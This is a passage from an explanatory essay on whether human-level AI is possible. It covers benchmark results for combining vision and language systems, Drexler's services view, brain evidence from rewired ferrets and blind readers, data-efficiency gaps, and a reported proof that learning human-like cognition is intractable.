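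This line is lenient, because a new combination of old parts can be a real discovery. Attention was used in recurrent networks before the transformer, so by the first condition the transformer might count as only a modification. Someone who finds that absurd can draw a stricter line and count using rewards to train models to reason at length as a new method. The stronger version of the premise is then false for ARC, but the weaker version is well supported, because researchers found the new method within about five years after Chollet published the test.

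The main uncertainty is that OpenAI hasn't published the details of how it trained GPT-6 Astra. If the training relied on an idea from after August 2022, the last column of the table would need to change.

### What researchers still find missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its early 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question used the strict standard, so someone could agree with the majority and still expect reward training, tools and better memory to be enough. The survey also came out a year before ARC-AGI-3.

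Critics disagreed about what was missing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thought predicting words was a dead end and that machines needed to learn models of the physical world, mostly from video, and use them to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company with that aim. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objected in a 2025 interview that language models imitate people and don't keep learning from the results of their own actions. Marcus still wanted systems to use explicit symbols. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more favourable to scaling but thought one or two further breakthroughs might be needed, and often named continual learning as a gap.

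None of the four thought human level unreachable, and several of their proposals are close to current methods. LeCun's models are neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Sutton wants more of a kind of learning that developers already use, although a model that kept changing its weights throughout its deployment would differ greatly from today's. GPT-6 Astra learned each game by keeping its reasoning, without changing its weights, so its success doesn't address Sutton's objection. It does suggest that good memory can substitute for continual learning over the length of a game.

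ARC Prize has changed its view the most visibly in 2026. It had expected efficient learning to remain a human advantage, but it now treats Astra as a step change and is looking for a different gap. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test invention, using tasks that require new ideas and not only known ones. Mathematics already provides some evidence on invention, since Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. ARC Prize's organisers take such results to mean that AI can work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. They think ARC-AGI-4 still needs to test whether AI can also formulate the problems.

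## Whether different methods can be joined in one system

Even if image recognition and writing needed different methods, that alone wouldn't put human level out of reach. A separate system could do each task, and AI Impacts lets a set of systems count as superhuman AI. The methods have to be joined only for tasks that involve both, such as explaining a chart in a report, and engineers already have several ways to join them.

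### Ways of joining

The simplest way to join different methods is to route whole tasks. A small program reads each request, estimates which system will handle it best, sends it there and returns the answer. Unlike the router in a mixture of experts, which directs tokens inside one network, this program can choose between systems that have nothing in common. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), a test of office work with complex visual files, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led or shared the lead in five of ten industries, while two Google models led in science and healthcare. Sending each task to the leader in its industry would therefore have beaten any single model. But routing doesn't help when one task needs both methods, because the whole task goes to one system.

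A tool call lets one system use another partway through a task. Developers give a language model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. Other software then pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The tool could be a calculator, a search engine or a program that counts cells in a photograph, and how it works inside makes no difference to the model.

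A tool's result usually comes back as text, which can leave out much of a picture. Engineers can avoid this by attaching an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. Suppose each of these vectors has 1,024 numbers and the language model uses vectors of 4,096. A small added layer converts an image vector *v* into

$$h = Wv,$$

where *W* is a table of learned weights with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. The language model processes *h* alongside the vectors for words, and developers train the combination on pictures and text together. Detail can still go missing. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that one DeepSeek model with added vision modules resizes every image to roughly 800 by 800 pixels and gives it at most 384 tokens. Each token then covers about 1,700 pixels, which is plenty for recognising a dog but not much for a page of small print.

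Finally, a network can pass its work to an exact checker. The network proposes an answer, the checker accepts it or reports an error, and the network tries again. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a separate program can recognize correct answers, a network that is right only 20% of the time would succeed 89% of the time within ten independent attempts. Proof checkers are used this way, and so was the harness that made models test their rules for ARC's games against past moves. The method requires something exact to check, so it can confirm the figures in a report but not the quality of its writing.

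### General ability as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large enough collection of narrower services could have general intelligence instead of a single general system, provided that some of the services coordinate others and some develop new ones. In slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

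Different methods could be joined in one system the way an organisation joins specialists. A chemical company can do things no employee could do alone, because specialists in chemistry, finance and engineering learn their subjects separately and managers connect their work. The managers don't need to know most of what the specialists know.

Drexler pictures every possible task as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of the space. To find the right service, a program could represent tasks and services as vectors and compare a task *q* with a service *k* by their cosine similarity:

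$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}.$$

In a toy example with two numbers per vector, a request to name a dog's breed might be represented as (3, 1), an image classifier as (4, 1) and a translator as (1, 4). The request's cosine similarity is 0.997 with the classifier and 0.54 with the translator, so the system sends it to the classifier. If no existing service covers a task, a service that develops other services builds one that does.

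In 2019, Drexler expected many separate systems, partly because it seemed unlikely that one network design would be best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Transformers have since come to perform at or near the top in both images and text, which weakens that reason. Joining different methods is now less necessary, but Drexler's argument still holds if different methods turn out to be needed, since the services don't have to share one.

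A more serious limit is that the argument assumes knowledge comes in blocks that depend little on each other. That's true of organic chemistry and customer relations, but this is less clear for looking at a diagram and reasoning about it, since each new thought can change what one needs to look at next. Joining methods also only combines abilities that already exist, so if no available method could recognise silhouettes as well as people do, connecting all of them wouldn't help. A service that develops services would face the same problem as human engineers.

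### What gets lost in words

Suppose three black lines start at A, B and C on the left of a picture, cross several times, and end at 1, 2 and 3 on the right. The task is to describe the route of the line from A and say which number it reaches. One system can see but writes badly, and the other writes well but can't see.

If the first system begins by putting the picture into words, it might report that the line from A runs right, dips, and meets another line near the middle. Two lines leave that crossing towards the right, one slightly higher than the other, and the description fits both. The writing system has to guess. Guessing at six crossings would give the correct route only once in 64 tries. Even if the description led to the right branch 90% of the time at each crossing, the whole route would be right only

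$$0.9^6\approx 53\%$$

of the time, and the wrong routes would read just as fluently.

Information is lost only when the seeing system describes the picture in words before anyone has settled which details matter. The system could instead trace the line first and then pass on a list of coordinates, or just the turns and the final number, which would give the writing system all it needed.

In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open multimodal models on nine sets of questions about pictures, first with the picture and then with a caption written by another model in its place. One picture showed a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another cube. The caption described the yellow object as seeming "cylindrical or rounded", so a model that had correctly called it a cube from the picture called it a cylinder from the caption alone.

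In about a third of the 72 pairings of model and test, though, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the picture. Captions worked best for content that was easy to transcribe, such as text in an infographic, and less well for spatial relations. Some tests, however, required little visual information. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the models averaged 46.5% with pictures and 42.7% with neither picture nor caption. A good score with captions on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well words carry visual information.

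A conversation can recover some of what one description leaves out. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) describes how a blind woman, whom it calls Laura, looked for a stain on a blanket. She failed with ChatGPT's voice mode but succeeded on a video call with a sighted volunteer. This is a single case, and people are unusually good at helping each other in this way. Still, speech alone conveyed enough of what the volunteer saw for Laura to find the stain.

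### When methods would be incompatible

For two methods to be truly incompatible, all of these would have to hold for the same task:

- The task needs both methods at once, so that neither can finish its part before the other starts.
- The methods must exchange a lot of information very quickly.
- No common format can carry that information in a form both can use.

The tangled line fails the first condition because one system can trace the line before the other writes about it. A cartoonist who keeps adjusting the joke and the drawing to fit each other comes closer. But the cartoonist has hours to work, so the exchange between the two systems can be slow.

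Speed matters more in robotics than in describing a photograph or writing about a chart, which don't have to be done within milliseconds. GPT-6 Astra was too slow to control a four-legged robot's walk directly, but it could guide robot arms because ordinary software handled the joints. This division works as long as the fast part of a task needs only one of the methods.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the worst case, one system can pass the whole picture to the other, so a format always exists, but the receiving system might have no way to use it. For two neural networks, developers can usually train a connecting layer like *W*. A conventional program takes numbers or text, which networks can produce. Drexler similarly argues that networks can at worst use such programs through the interfaces people use now. So incompatibility is possible in principle, but unlikely for image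 recognition and writing.

### How joined systems compare

In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether sight and language could be joined through words alone. A small multimodal model with 7 billion parameters described the picture to a larger language model that received only text. The larger model reasoned about the answer and sent back requests for more detail. The two exchanged messages for up to five turns, and then the small model gave the final answer.

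The clearest comparison uses GPT-4o as the larger model, because it can see pictures itself. The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit of seeing the picture remained when the larger model relied on the conversation instead.

| Test | GPT-4o, no picture | GPT-4o joined to the small model | GPT-4o, seeing the picture | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 48.9% | 64.6% | 68.3% | 81% |
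| MMMU Pro, a stricter version | 29.4% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 75% |
| MathVista, mathematics with charts and diagrams | 30.9% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 108% |
| MathVision, competition mathematics | 28.8% | 32.8% | 36.4% | 53% |

Most of the benefit survived on three of the four tests. Some of the loss probably came from the small model being worse at seeing than GPT-4o, not from using words. The conversation added little, since limiting the small model to one reply lowered the MMMU Pro score by 1.6 points, to 48.3%.

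Huang and colleagues instead emphasise that DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, beat GPT-4o on three of the tests when joined to the same small model. On MathVision it scored 48.5%. But it had scored 42.6% without the images, which is more than GPT-4o scored with them, so its lead on that test came mainly from better reasoning.

Joining the models also made GPT-4o get some questions wrong that it could answer alone, because the small model misled it. And when Huang and colleagues generated conversations to train the small model, they discarded questions that up to eight attempts had failed to answer correctly. They say these attempts usually failed because the visual information was too complex or abstract to put into words.

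Joining a separate image encoder to a text model seems to reduce performance only modestly, and by less at larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) compared models built this way with models that processed pictures and text in one network from the start. The single network did better when both had the same total number of parameters and when both used the same amount of computation. But with the encoder fixed at 300 million parameters, the gap narrowed considerably as the text model grew. Starting from parts that were already trained favoured the joined design, and the single network then needed longer training to catch up.

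### Reading scientific images with tools

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 161 questions that biologists and chemists wrote about images from laboratory work. The tasks include counting cells and measuring features on a map of DNA. A question stayed in the test only if independent experts matched the reference answer or reached a consensus on it afterwards. The test therefore has no separate human score, but specialists can do these tasks.

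Leading models did badly when they had only the picture. The researchers then let them write and run code to enlarge, crop and measure it, which joins a neural network to exact programs. In one harness, OpenCode, the average scores over three attempts were:

| Model | Picture only | With tools | Tokens used with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times as many |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times as many |
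| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times as many |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times as many |

With tools, scores more than doubled for three of the five models, without any change to their weights. In one failure without tools, GLM-4.6V judged the length of a feature on a DNA map by what is typical for such features instead of measuring it, which a few lines of code can do exactly. But some of the gain came from showing the same network a closer view of the image, which isn't a different method. How well the parts are connected also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Tools help only models that can use them, since GLM-4.6V scored worse with them.

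Newer models do better on a stricter measure. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models code and image tools and counts a question as correct only if all three attempts are right. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi got only 45% right on all three attempts.

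One question is about the molecular weight of protein spot 22 on a gel, where a spot's height indicates its weight. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. The printed label "22" is 13 pixels above the spot, at a height that corresponds to about 53. Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked again and answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the reference bands and calculated about 48.7 for the spot. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times and drew grids and reference lines, but answered 50 to 70, apparently because it measured from the label and its arrow instead of the faint spot.

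If a model picks the wrong thing to measure, measuring it exactly doesn't correct the mistake. This is a particular problem for models without native vision, which the test also covers, because they have to use code to find the label, the arrow and the spot before they can measure anything.

### Errors, delay and money

A joined system often needs more steps, and each step can introduce a mistake that no checker catches. Extra steps also take time. Lau and colleagues object that scientists can read these images quickly without tools, and that a slow system would do less to speed up research.

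The price per question varies widely between models. On VIALS-AA, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% at $0.06 per question, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% at about thirty times that price. Experts took 16 minutes on average to answer a question and write out their reasons, which would cost $16 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. Even Grok 4.7, the most expensive model, cost only $1.77 per question. Price matters more in drug research, where one project can produce hundreds of thousands of images. Reading 100,000 of them would cost about $6,000 with Sol and $177,000 with Grok. Neither would be as reliable as an expert, since even the best model answers fewer than two-thirds of the questions correctly on every attempt.

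Longer jobs cost more. In the MKA test, models use code and web search for up to 250 turns to turn architectural drawings, medical scans and similar files into reports, spreadsheets and slides. Claude Fable 5.2 met 57% of the harder marking criteria, weighted by importance, at $31.97 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon met 54% for $6.29, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored within ten points of the top result for $1.11. Artificial Analysis reports no human score, so these results don't show how close the models are to professionals. Written documents were among the hardest outputs, and no model met more than 52% of the harder criteria on them.

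## What the human brain proves

The human brain can recognise what it sees and write about it, so at least one physical process can do both. Yoshua Bengio, in *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, calls people "living proof" that some level of intelligence is possible. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because a case of it exists. The argument holds unless the brain does something that no computer can do, as some philosophers and mathematicians believe.

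### Two limits

AI Impacts uses the whole human population, rather than a single brain, as its proof that human-level AI is possible. Its definition requires AI to do every task as well as whoever does it best, and no one person can do that. A brain may also hold only enough information for one career, in which case a machine that could do any career would have to store much more and might cost more than a brain. AI Impacts counts the cost of a task as the labour of the person who does it, and leaves out the cost of keeping everyone else alive.

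Most adults recognize images and write reasonably well, so this limit matters here only if "human level" means matching the best people, since the best ornithologist and the best novelist are probably not the same person.

The other limit is that a thing can exist without anyone being able to build it. People already make brains by having children, but as AI Impacts notes, that doesn't straightforwardly show that they can make any other system as intelligent. Parents don't need to know how a brain works, and the process produces only human brains.

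### Is intelligence like Niagara or a hash?

AI Impacts suggests two reasons people might be unable to build something physically possible. They may be able to refer to it but have no way to work out a description they can act on, or they may have the description but be unable to carry it out.

The hash function illustrates the first reason. SHA-256, a common one, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Someone who has only the string can do little better than guess inputs, and each guess has one chance in 2<sup>256</sup> of producing it. Finding a match would take about 10<sup>77</sup> guesses on average, or about 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years for a computer that tried a billion billion inputs a second.

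Reversing a hash by search is hopeless because a near miss doesn't help. An input with one wrong letter produces a string that matches the target in about half its bits, the same as an input with every letter wrong. Training a neural network, by contrast, depends on small changes to the parameters causing small changes in the loss, so that a program can tell which direction is better. In image recognition and writing, the loss falls smoothly with scale, and AI already does both tasks in part. If either task were like reversing a hash, networks would have stayed at chance until one happened to be perfect.

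The exact water of Niagara Falls illustrates both reasons. Nobody can list where all the water was, and a slightly wrong list would soon be useless. Suppose that errors in the water's position double every second (an invented rate). After *t* seconds, an initial error *δ*<sub>0</sub> has grown to

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,2^{t},$$

so an error of a billionth of a metre becomes an error of about a metre in 30 seconds, and the copy has to last ten minutes.

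Intelligence in general is a much easier target than an exact copy of one person's mind at one moment. Billions of people have brains that differ in their detailed wiring, and nearly all of them can recognise a dog, so a great many arrangements must work. The task is more like building any large waterfall, which engineers can do, than reproducing a particular one exactly.

AI Impacts thinks that neither reason applies to superhuman AI. The first does seem to apply slightly, because nobody can yet turn a living brain into a specification for a machine. But current methods don't need a specification, since training finds the parameters from examples.

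Evolution produced the human brain by keeping small improvements, so some path of small improvements must lead to human intelligence. Not every problem has such a path. Reversing a hash function doesn't, because a nearly correct guess gives no sign of being close. It is less clear how hard the path to intelligence was to find, since intelligent observers would see that evolution had succeeded on their planet even if it failed on almost all others. This doubt affects language more than sight. Good eyesight evolved separately in several groups of animals, including octopuses and vertebrates, while full language evolved only once, as far as anyone knows.

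### Evidence for a common mechanism

The brain might also show whether images and language need different methods. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, repeats much the same small circuit throughout. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his claim that the motor cortex has "nothing intrinsically motor" about it, and that the sensory cortex isn't intrinsically sensory either. On this view, areas do different jobs mainly because they have different connections.

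The inventor Jeff Hawkins later read this as a claim that the whole cortex runs one algorithm, which goes further than Mountcastle did. Mountcastle's review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), describes circuits that are basically similar within one large region but may differ between regions in their cells, connections and how they process signals.

The best-known experiment on the question used ferrets. In a normal ferret's visual cortex, each neuron responds most to edges at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to the same angle sit together in a regular map. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested whether such a map depends on the tissue or on the signals it receives. In one-day-old ferrets, they surgically cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex. Nerve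 fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

When the animals were adults, neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angles as those in normal visual cortex. They also formed a map of angles, though a cruder one. Such maps contain "pinwheels", points where the regions for all the angles meet. The rewired cortex had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. These figures come from four rewired animals and three normal ones.

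The rewired ferrets could also use what they saw. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up in which ferrets told light from sound while relying mostly on the rewired pathway. When researchers destroyed the rewired cortex, the ferrets lost much of their ability to detect the light. Makin and Krakauer point out that detecting a light doesn't require a map of angles, so the test didn't show that the animals used the map.

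Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, add that the ferret result covers only areas that receive signals from the senses, and that these areas might well share a design for recognising patterns. They knew of no successful attempt to route vision into the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. So the result is decent evidence that seeing and hearing share a mechanism, but it can't be evidence about language.

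### Language in the visual cortex

People born blind provide evidence about language. For *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people as they listened to speech. The occipital cortex, at the back of the head, normally handles vision. Earlier studies had found it active in blind people during verbal tasks, but those tasks were often harder than the comparison tasks, so the activity might only have reflected effort.

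Bedny and colleagues therefore made the sentences the easiest material. In the second of two experiments, 11 people born blind and 17 sighted people heard seven seconds of one of five kinds of sound. They then heard a short probe, such as a single word, and judged whether it had been part of the earlier sound.

| Material | Sentence structure | Real content words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
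| Sentences | yes | yes | 82% |
| Sentences with nonsense content words | yes | no | 80% |
| Lists of words | no | yes | 80% |
| Speech played backwards | no | no | 76% |
| Lists of nonsense words | no | no | 72% |

Parts of the left occipital cortex in blind people responded more when the material had sentence structure, and more when it had real words. The usual language areas of sighted people showed the same pattern. If the activity reflected effort, it should instead have been highest for the nonsense lists. The comparison included only seven or eight blind people for each region, but the first experiment, which used short stories, also found a stronger response to language than to a harder task with backward speech.

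The age at which people lose their sight seems to matter. In a follow-up, *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues found this response to sentences only in people blind from birth, not in those who lost their sight later.

Researchers still dispute what the finding means. Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex never takes on truly new computations, and that blindness only strengthens existing connections and abilities. They note that children whose congenital cataracts are removed as late as age 12 can immediately see something, which would be odd if language had taken over their visual cortex. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reply that stronger existing connections don't seem enough to explain why the area responds to things like the complexity of a sentence. But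 they don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation.

Bedny and colleagues also cautioned that the visual cortex of their blind participants might carry out only some of the steps language requires, or carry them out differently. These participants still had normal language areas, so the visual cortex had joined in language processing without replacing those areas.

### Evidence for many mechanisms

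The sighted brain has specialised areas that respond mostly to faces or to places. Xiao and colleagues report that these areas also respond in people born blind when they touch models of faces and scenes. The areas seem to keep their function even when the information comes through a different sense.

Language has its own network in the brain, which the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has spent much of her career mapping. Her group's *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combined scans of more than 800 people. *Commentary on “The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension”* (Caplan, 2014) summarises her claim that the network is stable across people and languages, and separate from the areas that become active whenever a task gets harder. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in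 the broader organization* found that meaningful sentences activated the network while neighbouring networks barely responded.

However, the language network shows that the brain divides its work, but not that each part uses a different kind of computation. Two copies of one program can run in different rooms on different data. The sub-networks in a mixture of experts share one design, yet many come to specialise in one kind of data.

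Marcus and colleagues make a case that addresses computation directly. They propose that the cortex contains many different building blocks, and list candidates for them. Visual areas might classify patterns quickly by passing signals through layers of detectors. Prefrontal areas might keep information in mind through activity that sustains itself. Language might need variable binding, which ties a role such as "subject" to whatever fills it. In one theory, the brain represents both the role and the word as lists of numbers and combines them with an operation ⊗:

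$$\text{subject}\otimes\text{dog}.$$

The same connections would produce subject ⊗ cat if the input were "cat", so the brain could handle sentences it had never met.

Marcus and colleagues' evidence is that brain tissue differs from place to place. Cells of one common type have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive signals, in prefrontal cortex as in primary visual areas. Neurons in frontal cortex are also more likely to connect back to each other, and the mix of cell types varies between areas. These differences are better evidence than location alone that areas use different methods, but they are not conclusive, because one learning rule could work in circuits with different settings. Marcus and colleagues call their own list a preliminary guess.

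Whether the cortex uses one general method or many may not matter much for AI Impacts' premise, because either way the brain counts against the worry that recognising images and writing are incompatible. If the cortex uses one method, a single method can handle both images and language. If it uses many, the brain shows that different methods can be joined in one system that lets people talk about what they see as they see it.

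### The data gap

Brains need far less data than current AI, which is the best evidence that they learn differently. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Meta's language model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Since a token is typically about three quarters of an English word, a child would need about 1.5 million years to encounter that much text.

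The comparison is a little unfair, since Llama 3 also learned programming, several languages and more facts than any child knows. Grammar is a better test because children master it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentence structure much as adults do.

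Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A common test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

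In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and their pooled judgements reach 96%. The gap between models and people is wider on the rarer constructions that linguists cite as especially hard to learn from examples. On a test of these, a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions, even when trained on more text.

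These scores may make the models look better than they are, because most models read their training text three to ten times, while a child hears each remark once. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the challenge also sets no limit on computation.

GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn by different computations, though they also suggest that children may use information that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking.

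Meaning seems harder than grammar to learn from so little text. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and of facts about the world improved less than that of models trained on artificially generated text. The models resembled children in one respect, since the words to which they assigned higher probabilities tended to be words that children learn well.

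#### Learning to see from a child's view

The gap has started to close in vision. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, which is about three months of waking life. The network receives one full frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. Because so little of the second frame is visible, the network must get the appearance of objects from the first frame and use the visible patches to infer what moved.

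The researchers can then use the network to answer questions about a picture without training it further. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the network moves with it.

The model was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It outlined objects as well as several systems trained on human-made labels, though not as well as the best one. Training on only 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. Another leading method did noticeably worse when trained on the children's videos, so the choice of training task probably accounts for part of the gain.

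The study has no human scores. Aw and colleagues expected people to be nearly perfect, so they compared the model with specialised systems instead. They also didn't test whether the model could name objects or recognise silhouettes. Still, the model is a transformer that learns by gradient descent, so its results show that neural networks can learn much more from a child-sized amount of video than they used to.

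### Did evolution do some of the learning?

One explanation for the data gap is that children don't start from nothing. According to *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, researchers have generally taken the speed of language learning as a sign of strong innate adaptations. If evolution did part of the learning, a child's 100 million words are more like the later part of a model's training than all of it, and comparing them with 15 trillion tokens exaggerates the difference.

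Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits, and only some of them concern the brain. GPT-3's parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits, more than 450 times as many. English and writing are also too recent for evolution to have built in knowledge of them, since writing is only about 5,000 years old.

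Aw and colleagues distinguish innate content, such as a built-in concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as a goal for learning or a pattern of wiring. The genome has room for some innate content, but it probably supplies mostly learning machinery, which amounts to a good inductive bias. If so, the reply explains the data gap but leaves a difference in method, because methods can differ in how good their inductive biases are.

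Children also get more than words. At 1,024 patches per frame, as in Aw and colleagues' model, 868 hours of video at three frames a second contains nearly 10 billion patches, though most of them repeat what came before. But blind children develop normal language abilities, as Bedny and colleagues point out, so sight can't be the main reason children learn language so efficiently. Touch and conversation might still explain some of that efficiency.

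### If the brain's method is very different

If the brain learns in a very different way from today's methods, its success is evidence that some other method works. It therefore gives less support to the stronger version of the premise, that modified versions of today's methods will be enough. It still supports the weaker version, because even if neural networks stopped improving, people would know that at least one other method works and could try to discover it.

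Today's methods could also reach the same performance by another route, since the premise sets no limit on how much a machine may read first. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores on grammar still take "inhuman amounts of data", which a computer can be given. AI Impacts similarly points out that the brain evolved under tight limits on energy and head size, which a data centre doesn't have. Separately trained networks even develop some of the same internal structure, so a different route need not produce an entirely different one.

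Training on more data is least promising for languages with little text. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of child-appropriate text in more than 45 languages, with a target of only a million words for each of the languages with the least material. A child growing up with one of these languages hears far more than that before starting school. To write the language as well as its speakers do, a model would have to transfer most of what it needs from other languages or learn about as much from each sentence as a child does.

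## Arguments that human level cannot be learned or computed

Showing that machines will never reach human level would take a proof, not just evidence that they learn differently from brains, and several researchers have offered one. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, explain that an impossibility theorem can show either that one particular problem has no solution as stated, or that a set of problems has no general solution. Even when a set has no general solution, many problems in it may be solvable. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, but anyone can see that a program which prints one word and then ends will stop. A proof that a large set of learning problems has no general solution therefore matters to AI Impacts' premise only if image recognition or writing is among the problems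 that can't be solved.

### A proof that learning is intractable

The most direct challenge comes from Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), who accept, at least for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". On their view, a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but nobody could find it by learning from data in a realistic time. They mean this to cover every learning method, including ones not yet invented. If they are right, even the weaker version of AI Impacts' premise is doubtful.

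They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions, with error-free data and any learning method available. Ingenia draws pairs (*s*, *b*) from a distribution 𝒟, where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. Each situation is a string of *n* bits, so *n* measures how complex situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those a person might show in situation *s*. If *B* has 1,000 behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* has ten, a random choice from *B* is human-like 1% of the time.

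Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most *K* bits that runs an algorithm *A*. Let *q* be the chance that *A* responds to a randomly drawn situation with something a person might do. With probability at least *δ*(*n*), the program that Ingenia finds must satisfy

$$q-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\ \ge\ \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat it. Both *δ* and *ε* can be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. So Ingenia may fail on most attempts, and when an attempt succeeds, *A* only has to do somewhat better than chance.

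"Intractable" here means that no method can do this in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Even at *n* = 100, *n*² is only 10,000, while an exponential such as 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof works by linking AI-by-Learning to a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, along with a number *k* and a promise that one of two cases holds:

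$$\text{Perfect:}\quad \Pr[M(x)=y]=1\ \text{ for some efficient program } M \text{ of size at most } k$$

$$\text{Chance:}\quad \Pr[M(x)=y]\le\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}\ \text{ for every program } M \text{ of size at most } k$$

The constant *c* lies between 0 and 1. If *c* is ½ and *n* is 10,000, then in the chance case no program of the permitted size beats a coin toss by more than about 10<sup>−30</sup>. The solver only has to determine which case holds.

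The obvious approach is to search for the perfect program, but there are about 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs to try. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. His proof relies on the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly, even by a method that uses random choices. Most computer scientists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

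Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning, and use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as what a person did in it. There are two possible behaviours, so chance is ½.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times on fresh samples, with *K* = *k*, to get many candidate programs.
3. Test every candidate on new samples and keep the best.
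4. If the best one clearly beats ½, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

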